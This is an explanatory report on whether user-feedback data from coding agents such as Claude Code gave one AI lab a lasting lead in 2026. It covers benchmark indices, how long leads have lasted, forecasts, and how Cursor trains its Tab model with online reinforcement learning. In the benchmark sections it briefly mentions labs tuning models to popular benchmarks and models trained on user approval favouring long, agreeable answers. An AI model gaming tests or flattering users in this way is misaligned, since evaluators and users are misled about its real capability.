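# Whether user-feedback data put one AI lab ahead of its rivals in 2026

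## What a data flywheel is and why it might separate the labs

A data flywheel is a loop in which people use a product, the company uses records of that use to improve it, and the better product draws more people. Here the product is an AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, and the records are usage data, which show what people ask the model, what it does, and how they respond. If the effect is strong enough, the developer that gets the most useful data from its users should improve fastest, and its rivals should fall further behind with every release.

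In 2026 people applied the idea mainly to coding agents, which are models that write, run and edit software over many steps. Companies moved en masse to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, between the end of 2025 and the early months of 2026, according to Laura Bratton's *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*. So Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company training models at or near the best current capability), began the year with an unusually large number of professional users. People disagree about whether data from those users gave Anthropic a better model than its rivals could build without it.

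### How a lab makes a model

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes in chunks of words called tokens. It predicts the next token from the ones before it and repeats this step to write a whole answer, as Nathan Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Labs build this ability in pretraining, when they run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions.

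After pretraining, a model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant, so labs give it further training, called post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) sorts the methods into supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate worked examples; training on human feedback, where it learns from people's preferences among answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score, called the reward. A reward is verifiable when a mechanical check can supply it, such as a test that a program passes or fails.

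To train models with RL, labs buy or build environments, each with a task, tools and a way of scoring the result. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that make environments for skills like navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.

Lambert (2026) argues in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that this later stage, post-training, went from a fairly lightweight process to the main driver of frontier progress in 18 months. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, credit RL with bringing out abilities in coding agents that pretraining alone does not deliver. The shift matters to the flywheel because every large lab can gather much the same public text, but practice tasks drawn from real work have to come from people who do that work.

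### The four links

SemiAnalysis' *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* describes Claude Code as a tool that reads a user's codebase, plans a job in several steps and carries it out, taking direction from the user along the way. The record of one session can therefore contain the request, the files the agent read, the commands it ran, the resulting errors, the user's corrections, and some trace of whether the user kept the code. Part of this is feedback signal, meaning anything that shows whether an output was good, and the rest at least shows a lab what people want done.

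For such records to put a lab ahead, four things have to happen in turn:

1. Use leaves records that the lab may store and train on.
2. The lab extracts a usable training signal from them.
3. Training on that signal makes the next model better at what users need.
4. The better model wins more use.

Meta describes its data flywheel in unusually plain terms in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on its chat models. The team releases each finalised version through an internal interface, where data vendors, user researchers and content specialists talk to it and give feedback. The team also logs millions of real conversations from the public product and searches them for high-quality samples. Data from both sources go through annotation into a training set that the team keeps refreshing. The traffic is on-policy, meaning that the model being trained produced the responses, so the data show that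 model's own mistakes. Meta's main target was engagement, though, and a model that people enjoy chatting with does not necessarily fix more bugs.

At present, a better model seems able to win users quickly, but it can lose them just as quickly to the next one. Nothing stops a programmer from starting a project with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and finishing it with Claude Code, as Patel points out in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*.

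People who accept every link in the loop can still disagree about how large a lead it produces. Suppose a lab starts with 10% more useful usage than its rival, and one trip round the loop turns that edge into a further 5%. The next trip adds 2.5%, then 1.25%, and the edge settles near 20%. In general, if each trip returns a fraction *g* of the edge that went into it, a starting edge *E* grows towards *E*/(1 − *g*) as long as *g* is below one. If *g* reaches one, the edge grows without limit. Since *g* is roughly the product of the strengths of the four links, a single weak link (customers who refuse to share data, say, or a signal too noisy to train on) can keep *g* low, so that a real flywheel produces only a modest lead that stops growing.

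### Two loops that look similar

Popularity also brings money. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that computing capacity costs roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. A lab with that margin can fund more capacity from sales, outbid other buyers for it, and use it for training. This loop requires only paying customers. A bank whose contract specifies zero data retention, under which the provider does not store its prompts and outputs, contributes revenue like any other customer but adds almost no data to the flywheel.

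Research automation, a lab's use of its own models to speed up its AI research, could in principle run without outside users. Dwarkesh Patel relied on this idea when he brought his forecast of superintelligence forward to 2030 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* also places research automation before learning in deployment. Its author expects rapid gains in AI research inside a data centre, followed by a phase in which AI becomes expert in thousands of specific domains by learning from data in each.

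A successful coding product strengthens all three loops at once. The flywheel would lead us to expect the lab with the most users to also have the best model, but the other two loops would lead us to expect this about equally.

### The case for a lead

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, April 2026), Lambert argues that because RL now dominates training, progress depends on having the right tasks to practise on. Those tasks are becoming harder to find in public. GitHub has plenty of code that anyone can learn from, but the data for newer targets such as accounting, law and healthcare is more private, as Lambert (2026) observes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. A lab whose agents people already use in their jobs has access to that work, and might be able to run RL directly on users' feedback. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed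 labs can dominate.

Lambert compares closed labs with the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and he mentions Claude Code and Codex together. If his argument is right, Anthropic and OpenAI should both pull ahead of the open-weight developers. Concluding that one closed lab will lead the others takes two more assumptions, which Lambert doesn't argue for: that useful usage is spread unevenly among the closed labs, and that the returns to extra usage haven't flattened out by the time a lab has as many users as OpenAI.

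Lambert also gives a reason for doubt. The leading American labs pay very large sums for new environments, and he reports that fast followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. If purchased environments are a decent substitute for real usage, the advantage only delays the followers. As of April, he was also surprised that the best closed models did not already have a growing lead, given how much more computing power was behind them.

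His argument would be supported if the gap between closed and open models widened on private, messy knowledge work but stayed narrow on well-established coding benchmarks. The claim that feedback data put a single lab ahead needs stronger evidence. The ranking among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to follow their shares of useful usage, and ideally a training comparison would show that the data caused the difference.

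MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data*, an investor's essay from July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. It assumes that the leading labs all have access to similar computing power and talent. It also argues that researchers move between employers and that investors cite culture when they can find no other advantage, so data is the most reasonable candidate for a durable one. To describe the flywheel, the essay quotes a social-media post by someone called Jukan, who was relaying an argument heard at ICML, a machine-learning conference. According to the post, Claude Code pioneered its category at scale and so acquired one of the largest pools of users. More users produce more real-world coding data, which improves Claude Code, and the improvement attracts more users.

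That testimony is third-hand and was meant to promote a different company. xAI, the maker of Grok, had acquired the coding tool Cursor. According to this account, Cursor probably had a much larger user base and coding dataset than Codex, and xAI might overtake OpenAI by training on that data. But if that works, a rival can buy usage data, which weakens the case that such data produces a permanent lead.

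The argument by elimination is also weak where it rules out computing power. The author thought it silly to argue that OpenAI or Anthropic would have more computing power than Alphabet or Meta within three or four years. A month later, Dylan Patel projected that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable supply by 2028. If he is even roughly right, computing power is again a possible explanation.

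There is better evidence for the broader premise that data is what separates models. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that compared the data and model designs of 2019 with later ones, up to 2025. Better data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold (the same performance for a twelfth of the computing), and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. However, the experiment used small training runs and concerned pretraining, so it doesn't estimate how much a million logged coding sessions would improve a model.

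*The Salience of Data* is fairly tentative. Claude Code had found its market only in December 2025, so the flywheel was less than a year old, and Codex was gaining ground. In August, the same writer's *Rethinking the Data Moat*, published by MBI Deep Dives, described a partial rethink prompted by arguments from two AI researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had asked how much models would still improve if computing power or data stayed constant. The Cursor purchase offers a cleaner test than most. The premise will have much stronger support if Grok's coding improves sharply once xAI trains on Cursor's records, and by more than its extra computing power would explain. A growing edge for Claude Code as the flywheel ages would also support the premise, but less strongly.

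### The case against

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that the flywheels people had already proclaimed, from user engagement with chatbots and from synthetic data, had done very little to diminish competition. He wrote that the three biggest labs traded the top three places at least once a month, with others close behind. He does not claim to know what neutralised the advantages, but suggests poached staff, rumour and reverse engineering as possible explanations.

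Van Hautte (2024), in *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on*, made a forecast in April of that year that is specific enough to check: companies able to capitalise on user data would pull ahead of everyone else over the rest of the year. The forecast was based on search engines, where Google won its lead with a better algorithm and then used its volume of usage to keep it. Van Hautte, a co-founder of the HR-software company TechWolf, expected OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta to benefit, but did not list Anthropic. Meta could put its model in front of more than 3 billion people a day.

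How much this record proves depends on whether coding agents resemble chatbots. A conversation often ends with no sign of whether the answer was right, while a program runs or fails, and its user keeps it or throws it away. Patel's failed flywheels mostly relied on the less informative kind of data, so they are weaker evidence about Claude Code than they first appear. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, raises an objection that does not depend on this history. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that much proprietary data is the product of human work, and that competitors can recreate it now that AI can do that work. He makes an exception for information that customers entrust to a company for their own benefit, such as a financial portfolio, but such information improves the service and does not teach a model general skills.

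If the top labs kept overtaking one another through 2026, with coding agents in wide use all year, that would strengthen the case for Patel's scepticism. One lab holding first place through several rounds of rival releases would count against it.

### Continual learning and a runaway lead

The flywheel could turn much faster if models had continual learning, the ability to keep learning lasting skills from their work after deployment. Current products approximate this by saving notes. ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Claude Code records their preferences and feedback in an "auto memory", as Julia Hornstein describes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. A model that updated its own weights every day with lessons from millions of sessions would improve without waiting for the next training run.

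Patel argued in December that even this would not let the first lab pull far ahead. He expects continual learning to arrive in stages, as in-context learning did. GPT-3 showed that a model could pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and labs are still improving that ability. In his view, one lab will make early progress, people will try the feature and learn how it works, and the other labs will copy it. He grants that a lab that suddenly produced a complete solution would win, but he thinks human-level continual learning is another 5 to 10 years away.

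By August 2026 Patel's emphasis had changed. He wrote in the Dwarkesh Podcast predictions that when deployment becomes part of training, "the returns to being ahead will accelerate", and the leading labs will gain a moat that they currently lack. The two positions are compatible, since the later one describes a world in which the technique already works. But the August argument exposes a gap in the December one, because a rival can copy the method without getting the experience. A lab that adopts the technique six months late, with half the users, has less to learn from each day after that. Part of the moat Patel has in mind is customer lock-in. An agent with months of context on a company is hard to replace, so the company has a reason to keep it even if the underlying model is no better than its rivals'.

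Lambert doubts that the field needs this breakthrough. In an earlier reply to Patel on Interconnects, he treated continual learning as a systems problem, in which longer context, better memory and more computing power would produce something that looks like continual learning. In that case, much of the learning could stay in each customer's own files. The product would get better for that customer, but the lab's next model would gain little unless the lab also trained on the sessions.

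Experts have disagreed about how close the stronger form is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts Patel and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who both regard its absence as a major obstacle, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is more hopeful. It had not arrived by September 2026. That month, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that if 2036 turns out to be disappointing, a failure to solve continual learning would be part of the most likely technical explanation. Any lead from usage data in 2026 would therefore have had to come from the slower loop, in which a lab collects records, trains on them and ships a new model some months later.

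## Deciding what counts as pulling ahead, and how often it happens

Whether that slower loop put a lab ahead depends on how a lead is defined. Here, a lead means the gap between one lab's best released model and the best released model from any other lab, measured either in points on an index or in months of progress. The usual indices all have quirks large enough to create or erase a typical lead, so how an index is built matters about as much as which lab ranks first on it.

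### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model. A plain average wouldn't work because models released years apart were rarely tested on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark that distinguished between models in 2023 is now too easy to distinguish between current ones.

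*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It supposes that a model's accuracy on a benchmark rises roughly in line with its capability, except where the benchmark is so hard that everyone gets 0% or so easy that everyone gets 100%. With the corners smoothed off, that gives an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

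*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A computer fits all three at once, across every model and benchmark, to match the recorded scores as closely as possible. On a made-up benchmark with *D* = 150 and *a* = 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% and a model at 155 should score 73%. Models at 165 and 170 should score 95% and 98%, so the same five-point difference in capability barely shows, and measuring it takes a harder benchmark.

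Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) to 150. When the index launched, five points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an independent evaluator. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

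Epoch AI calculates error bars by redoing the fit on 500 resampled versions of the data. Its September 2026 table gives Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top model of June, a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. Errors partly cancel when two models have taken similar tests, so the ranking is a bit more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest, but a gap of under a point is still weak evidence that one model is better.

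Which model ranks first also depends on the table used, because refitting with new models and benchmarks shifts the old scores. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place by 161 to 160. Epoch AI's figures from early July had GPT-5.5 Pro back in front by 161.3 to 161.0, and the September table reversed the order again. The leader at the end of 2025 also differs between tables. An Epoch AI table from an earlier fit has Google's Gemini 3 Pro ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, while the September table has GPT-5.2 Pro ahead of Gemini 3 Pro by 155.1 to 153.1.

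Part of that second reversal came from a decision about what counts as a model. The earlier table gave GPT-5.2 and its slower, more expensive Pro version one shared score, while the later table scores them separately. In the July figures, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 2.7 points above the standard GPT-5.5, so leaving out the Pro version turns Anthropic's deficit of 0.3 points into a lead of 2.4.

Epoch also takes some scores from developers' own reports, which can be selective. It offsets this with its own tests and independent leaderboards, but it can't fully correct for labs that tune their models to popular benchmarks. A specialised model can also get a low overall score while being excellent in its own field. This matters for the flywheel because records from a coding agent should improve coding first. Epoch has a separate ECI for software engineering, and a working flywheel would probably raise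 that index before the general one.

### The Artificial Analysis index and the Arena

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on tests that the company Artificial Analysis runs itself. Version 5, launched on October 27, has nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). FrontierCode 2.0, one of the most heavily weighted tests, counts for 15% of the total. It consists of 132 coding tasks in real open-source projects, each graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change.

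In an average like this, the choice of weights can determine which model comes first. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Opus scored four points higher on FrontierCode, while Astra scored four points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. If Artificial Analysis had moved FrontierCode's 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra would have gained 1.2 points on Opus, enough to erase Opus's lead, allowing for rounding.

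The tests are also fairly small. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 70 tasks for Terminal-Bench-Science and 40 questions for CritPt, a physics test. If the tasks are a random sample of the work they represent, a model that passes 46% of FrontierCode has a standard error of about four points on that test. On CritPt, the standard error is closer to eight points, and on the whole index it is between one and two. Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the error in the gap between them, but a one-point lead is within the noise here too.

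New versions can move gaps much further than that. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5. No model release explained the difference. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, and 60% of the index now uses private questions or held-out answers. The old public tests may have overstated the abilities of open-weight models. Epoch mentions some evidence that developers of these models tune to benchmarks more aggressively. Or the new tests may just spread scores out more. Either way, the nine extra points came from the change in tests, and a forecaster would have been wrong to read them as a year of progress by closed labs.

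A model's score also depends on effort, meaning how much computation it may spend on a task before it answers. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where each task costs about ten times as much. That 23-point spread is nearly three times the gap between Opus 5.5 and the best Google model on the list. The ranking at maximum effort shows what labs can do when cost doesn't matter. It does matter to most users, and GPT-6.1 Sol came within about three points of Opus 5.5 at roughly an eighth of the cost.

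An index can also score only the released product. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, the model's safeguards passed 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The score therefore mixes two models. The index also leaves out anything a lab has trained but not released.

Alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for comparing models over time, which it describes as a single scale that stays consistent over the years. According to the company's *AI Trends*, the Progress Index uses item response theory, the same family of methods as the ECI, and takes each model at its best-scoring effort setting. The Progress Index is better than the Intelligence Index for judging whether a gap has widened. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, had used the Intelligence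 Index to show the race since 2023, but switched to the ECI in November because version 5 re-scored only the newest models.

On the Arena, a visitor types a request, sees two answers from unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns millions of these votes into ratings. In the usual formula, the chance that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400)), where *R*A and *R*B are their ratings. A model with a 20-point lead over another would win about 53 of every 100 votes between them.

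Arena votes record what people like, and people like answers that are long, nicely formatted and agreeable. The Arena offers a "style control" setting to adjust for length and formatting, but no setting can adjust for voters who don't know the right answer. A lab that trains on its users' approval is also training for almost exactly what the Arena measures, so the usage data behind the flywheel should help most on the measure that is least informative about capability. An Arena lead is better treated as supporting evidence than as one of the two indices that a serious claim should rest on.

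### Turning points into months

The same three-point gap takes longer to close when progress is slow. Dividing the gap by the number of points the best models gain per month expresses it in months.

Estimates of the pace differ. In early 2026, a common round number was 15 points a year on the ECI. In its September analysis, Epoch AI estimated 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, up from 6 before that. Epoch AI had earlier linked the acceleration to those models and to the labs' growing focus on reinforcement learning.

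Some evidence from later in the year points to a faster pace. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and fitted a trend to its models, including unreleased ones. Globaia reports that the models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Adding other labs' models cut the speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4 times, or about 21 points a year. Two points a month, or 24 a year, lies between the estimates of 21 and 29. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models since January implies the same rate, since it equates a gap of 8 points with four months.

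| Pace | Three points are worth | Three months are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (before reasoning models) | 6.0 months | 1.5 points |
| 14 points a year | 2.6 months | 3.5 points |
| 15 points a year | 2.4 months | 3.8 points |
| 24 points a year (2 a month) | 1.5 months | 6.0 points |
| 29 points a year | 1.2 months | 7.3 points |

The same three-point lead equals 2.4 months at the older pace and 1.5 months at the newer one. If progress did speed up during 2026, a lab could keep its lead in points while losing a third or more of it in time. People arguing that a lab pulled ahead therefore have a reason to quote points, while those who disagree have a reason to quote months at the fastest pace available. The sensible rule is to use the pace that held while the lead existed, and to say if another pace would change the verdict.

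Another way to measure the lag, which doesn't require a pace of progress, is to count the time since the leading lab first released a model that scored at least as high as the rival's current best. This works on any scale that stays fixed, including the Progress Index, but the estimate jumps because labs release models at intervals.

### Three tests and a condition

People can use "pulling ahead" to make claims of very different strength, and they can switch between those claims in an argument without anybody noticing. Three tests distinguish the claims.

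1. **First place at year's end.** The lab has the highest-scoring released model on December 31, 2026.
2. **A substantial lead.** The lab is ahead by at least three months of progress and stays that far ahead for 90 days, on two indices.
3. **A widening lead.** The lab's margin is larger after one round of rival releases than it was before, and larger again after a second round. A round ends when each of its two main rivals has put out a new top model.

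Some lab will always pass the first test, because one model is always in first place. With three labs in close contention, a well-timed December release could decide which lab does. Passing is therefore weak evidence for a flywheel, though finishing third would count somewhat against a lab having one.

The thresholds in the second test are partly a matter of judgement. A three-month lead equals 3.5 to 6 points on the ECI. The 90% intervals extend about three points either side of each score, so this is roughly the smallest gap the index can detect with any confidence. Three months is still a modest threshold, since Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. The 90-day requirement gives rivals time to respond. The test also requires a second index, because a lead on only one might reflect one organisation's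 choice of tests.

The widening test most closely matches what a flywheel should produce. Even if the gains soon level off, the gap should widen over the first couple of cycles. When labs simply take turns releasing models, the gap opens at each release and closes at the next rival one. A lab whose lead grew from one month to two might pass this test without passing the second, and that would be more interesting than a large lead that was shrinking.

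None of the three tests shows what caused a lead. Feedback data can be credited only if the lab would have failed the test it passed had it trained without its users' records and everything else stayed the same. A lab with a four-month lead, two weeks of which came from the data, doesn't meet this condition because it would have passed anyway. A lab with a 3.2-month lead and the same two weeks from data barely meets it. Because the same contribution can lead to either verdict, any verdict should also include the size of that contribution.

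### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI worked out which model had the highest ECI on each date since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. The longest leads since then were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for its o1-mini, and 84 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seventeen models had led since GPT-4 when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding in July, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

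The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times. That count is right for models, but OpenAI often displaced its own model, and the flywheel claim is about labs. Grouping the record-holders in the September table by lab gives nine changes by June 2026. Globaia counts 12, using a later fit that runs to November.

| Lab in the lead | From | Days held |
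|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 |

The 216-day lead consisted of four models in a row, o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, none of which led for more than 61 days. A lab that is doing well and releasing often replaces its own leading models quickly, so the seven-week figure for individual models is a poor guide to how long a lab stays in front.

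A constant-hazard model is a simple way to turn such records into a forecast. It assumes that the leader is equally likely to lose first place on any given day, however long it has been there. If leads last *m* months on average, the chance that one lasts at least *t* months is exp(−*t*/*m*). Suppose 12 leads filled the 27 months after GPT-4's ended. The average is then 2.25 months, and the chance that a given lead lasts at least six months is exp(−6/2.25), or about 7%.

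That 7% depends heavily on how leads are counted, starting with the number 12. Epoch's 17 leading models spanned about 28 months, which lowers the average lead to 1.65 months and the chance of one lasting six months to about 3%. If we count leads by lab instead of by model, the eight completed leads after GPT-4's average 104 days, and the chance rises to 17%. Including GPT-4's own lead raises it to 25%. Two of the eight later leads actually lasted more than six months, and a third fell short by only a few days.

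The assumption of a constant hazard is also materially wrong. Labs release new top models every few months, so a leader is safer just after its rivals have released than when they are overdue. The odds also differ between labs, as OpenAI's four later leads averaged 167 days, while the four held by Anthropic and Google averaged 41. Epoch applies no threshold for statistical significance, so some of these leads began or ended on differences well within the error bars. It expects that several leads would lengthen moderately if only significant changes counted.

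The second test covers a lead's size as well as its duration, and the September table allows a rough check of size on the ECI alone. GPT-4 passes easily. It stayed at least five points ahead of every other lab's model until Claude 3 Opus arrived, and five points was about ten months of progress at the slow pace of the time. None of the eight later leads passes. OpenAI came closest in the autumn of 2025, when GPT-5 and then GPT-5 Pro kept it 3.1 to 3.4 points ahead for 103 days. At 14 points a year, that lead equals between 2.6 and 2.9 months of progress.

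The biggest lead of the later period shrank by more than half in about a month. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it was 7.5 points ahead of any other lab's best model, a gap equal to more than six months of progress. Thirty-four days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and the gap fell to three points. OpenAI held first place for about 200 days. Its lead came from a new method, since it had been the first to release reasoning models. A flywheel lead should last longer, because a user base is harder to copy than a method.

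None of the eight leads passed. One standard way to estimate a probability from a record with no successes is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure. That gives one in ten per lead. Labs have begun three or four leads a year, so the prior probability that at least one lead in a given year is large enough and lasts long enough is about 30%. This is probably too high, because it ignores the requirement of a second index and Laplace's rule gives high estimates when the record is short. But GPT-4 shows that such a lead is possible.

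This 30% covers any lab and any cause. Someone who thinks usage data has a one-in-three chance of being decisive for such a lead should start from about 10%, or lower if the lab has to be Anthropic.

### What forecasters expected of 2026

In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, the forecasting company FutureSearch tried to predict which lab would lead at the end of the year. The report appeared soon after xAI raised $20 billion, when Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro were the leading models. Its author ranked five labs on five factors and then picked a winner.

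| Lab | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google has the best average, but the author chose Anthropic, giving more weight to talent and research automation. Anthropic comes out ahead only if those two factors get at least about 1.75 times the weight of the others. The author put Google and OpenAI in "perhaps a tied second place" and didn't state a probability.

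FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last of the five labs on data. Google had Search, YouTube, Gmail and Docs, and Meta had its social networks. ChatGPT was "starting to produce highly relevant data" for OpenAI. The author thought Anthropic was probably not ahead even on code. Yet its model seemed to be the best of the five, which FutureSearch took as fairly strong evidence that data matters less than people think.

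That inference is fairly weak. Across the five labs, the rank correlation between data and model quality is −0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the correlation between computing power and model quality is also −0.3, and few people would conclude that computing power hardly matters. Without Anthropic, both correlations are +0.4. Five labs are too few for this kind of argument, because one unusual lab can change the result.

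The ranking also groups very different things under "data". A huge archive of emails and videos is of limited use for teaching a model to fix software, while a log of coding sessions that includes the user's corrections might be very useful. FutureSearch mostly ranked existing archives like the emails and videos. By early 2026 Claude Code was bringing in new coding logs, but the forecast discusses Claude Code under research automation, as a tool that makes Anthropic's own staff more productive.

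So FutureSearch predicts that Anthropic will win through one of the loops that compete with the flywheel. If Anthropic finishes the year in first place, the forecast's author will be able to say, with some justification, that data had little to do with it. The first test can't show whether the flywheel or a competing loop was responsible.

Prediction markets offer prices, though from thin trading. The January prices that can still be found are for the narrower question of which company would rank second on the Arena, with style control on, at the end of that month. *Which company has the #2 AI model end of January?* shows xAI at 71%, Google at 8%, OpenAI at 2% and Anthropic at 1%. Accrue's listing of markets shows that a companion market on the best model settled in favour of Google at the end of January, and that the February one settled in favour of Anthropic four weeks later.

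A mid-June copy of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* has Anthropic at 67%, Google at 15%, OpenAI at 11% and xAI at 2.5%. Traders had put only $11,583 into the market, so one person with a few thousand dollars could have moved the price a long way. Fable 5 had come out days earlier, and the price may partly reflect that news. Even if the 67% is accurate, it is only the chance that Anthropic will be first on one date, and doesn't show how large the lead would be or where it would come from.

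## How user activity becomes a training signal

Usage data can give a lab a better model only if the lab can turn what its users do into changes to the model's weights. The best-documented case is probably Cursor, the code editor that xAI's parent company, SpaceX, finished buying in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). It has been called Grok Build since the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Cursor's engineers use production RL, which is reinforcement learning whose rewards come from real users of a deployed product. They record what users do, convert the records into rewards, update the weights, check that nothing has got worse, release the new version and start again.

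### Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press Tab to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model. At that time the model ran whenever a user typed a character or moved the cursor, handling more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor recorded whether the user accepted each suggestion.

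Wrong suggestions break a programmer's concentration. A smarter model only partly solves this, because sometimes the existing code doesn't contain enough information to predict the next edit, and then it is best to show nothing. In 2022, Cursor's rival GitHub Copilot used a separate filter for this. The filter scored each situation using 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing suggestions that users would reject, so they chose a policy gradient method.

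A policy gradient method is a form of RL that adjusts a model's policy, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the actions open to it. The update follows this formula:

∇*J* = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)]

Here *J* is the average reward, *s* is the situation (the state of the user's code), *a* is the action, *R* is the reward it earned, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*. ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to increase whatever follows it, and E is an average over many records. Each record nudges the model towards repeating its action. A larger reward makes the nudge bigger, and a negative reward reverses it.

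The engineers still have to choose the rewards. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. At 10% it is worth −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The threshold is the size of the penalty divided by the sum of that size and the reward for acceptance, so rewards of 0.85 and −0.15 would reproduce Copilot's 15%. The model doesn't need to be given *p*. It presumably learns to estimate it, because it can't earn a high reward otherwise. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

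The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer bad suggestions. This makes the product much more pleasant to use, but it is only slight evidence that the model got better at writing code.

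### Why the data has to be fresh

The formula averages over actions the current model would take. After one update, the existing records come from the previous model, so they no longer give the right direction for the next step. To get on-policy data again, Cursor has to release the new version and watch what users do with it. For Tab this took 1.5 to 2 hours, long enough for about 25 to 33 million requests.

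Companies in other industries often train on older records and correct for the mismatch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes systems that log the probability of each action they take. Training can then weight each record by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same action. The correction is manageable when an action is a single choice, such as a bid in an auction, but an agent's action may be a thousand tokens long. If each token is 1% more likely under the new model than under the old one, the record's weight is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. In practice, some tokens become less likely and partly offset the others, but a few records can still outweigh all the rest.

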